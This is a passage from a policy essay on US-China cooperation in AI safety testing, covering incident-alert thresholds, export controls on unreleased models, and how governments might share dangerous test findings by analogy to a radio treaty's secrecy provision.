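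EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not specify who will staff the channel or what will follow an alert. Without an agreed threshold, each government can decide afterwards that its own incident was too small to report, a choice that a radio operator did not have with an SOS. The G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet again, would be a good occasion to settle these details.

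Export controls could complicate joint testing. A foreign institute can test a publicly available model over the internet, but it might need permission from the developer's government to bring an unreleased model into its own laboratory and examine its internal workings. American export controls on models could impose this requirement on Chinese testers. Under a testing agreement, each member would therefore need to exempt secure evaluations from its export rules.

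### Findings too dangerous to publish

A test result can itself be dangerous. Suppose an American institute finds that a new model can break a code that protects bank payments. If the institute published the method, attackers could use it before the banks changed their systems.

Sharing the method only with other governments would not solve the problem. A treaty requiring members to share full test results would oblige the United States to give China and every other member a way to attack a code still in use. No American government would sign such a treaty, and China would presumably refuse to share a similar discovery of its own.

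Article 7 could be a model for a compromise. It let a station keep the details of a special device secret while its ordinary service stayed open to everyone. An AI institute could similarly report that a model had a dangerous ability and advise other countries on how to protect themselves, while keeping the method secret for a fixed period. Unlike Article 7, the AI rule should require the institute to disclose that it is keeping something secret.

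Other governments would still need a reason to believe the report. The United States could brief a close ally's experts in confidence and let them check the finding, but it would be much less likely to brief a rival.

A rival could sometimes check a code-breaking claim without learning the method, by encrypting a random message with the affected algorithm and asking the other side to read it. This test would reveal which algorithm was weak, and it would work only if the attack was already practical. Most other dangerous abilities cannot be demonstrated this way. For instance, an institute that found that a model could help design a deadly virus could not safely prove it to a doubtful government by producing the design.
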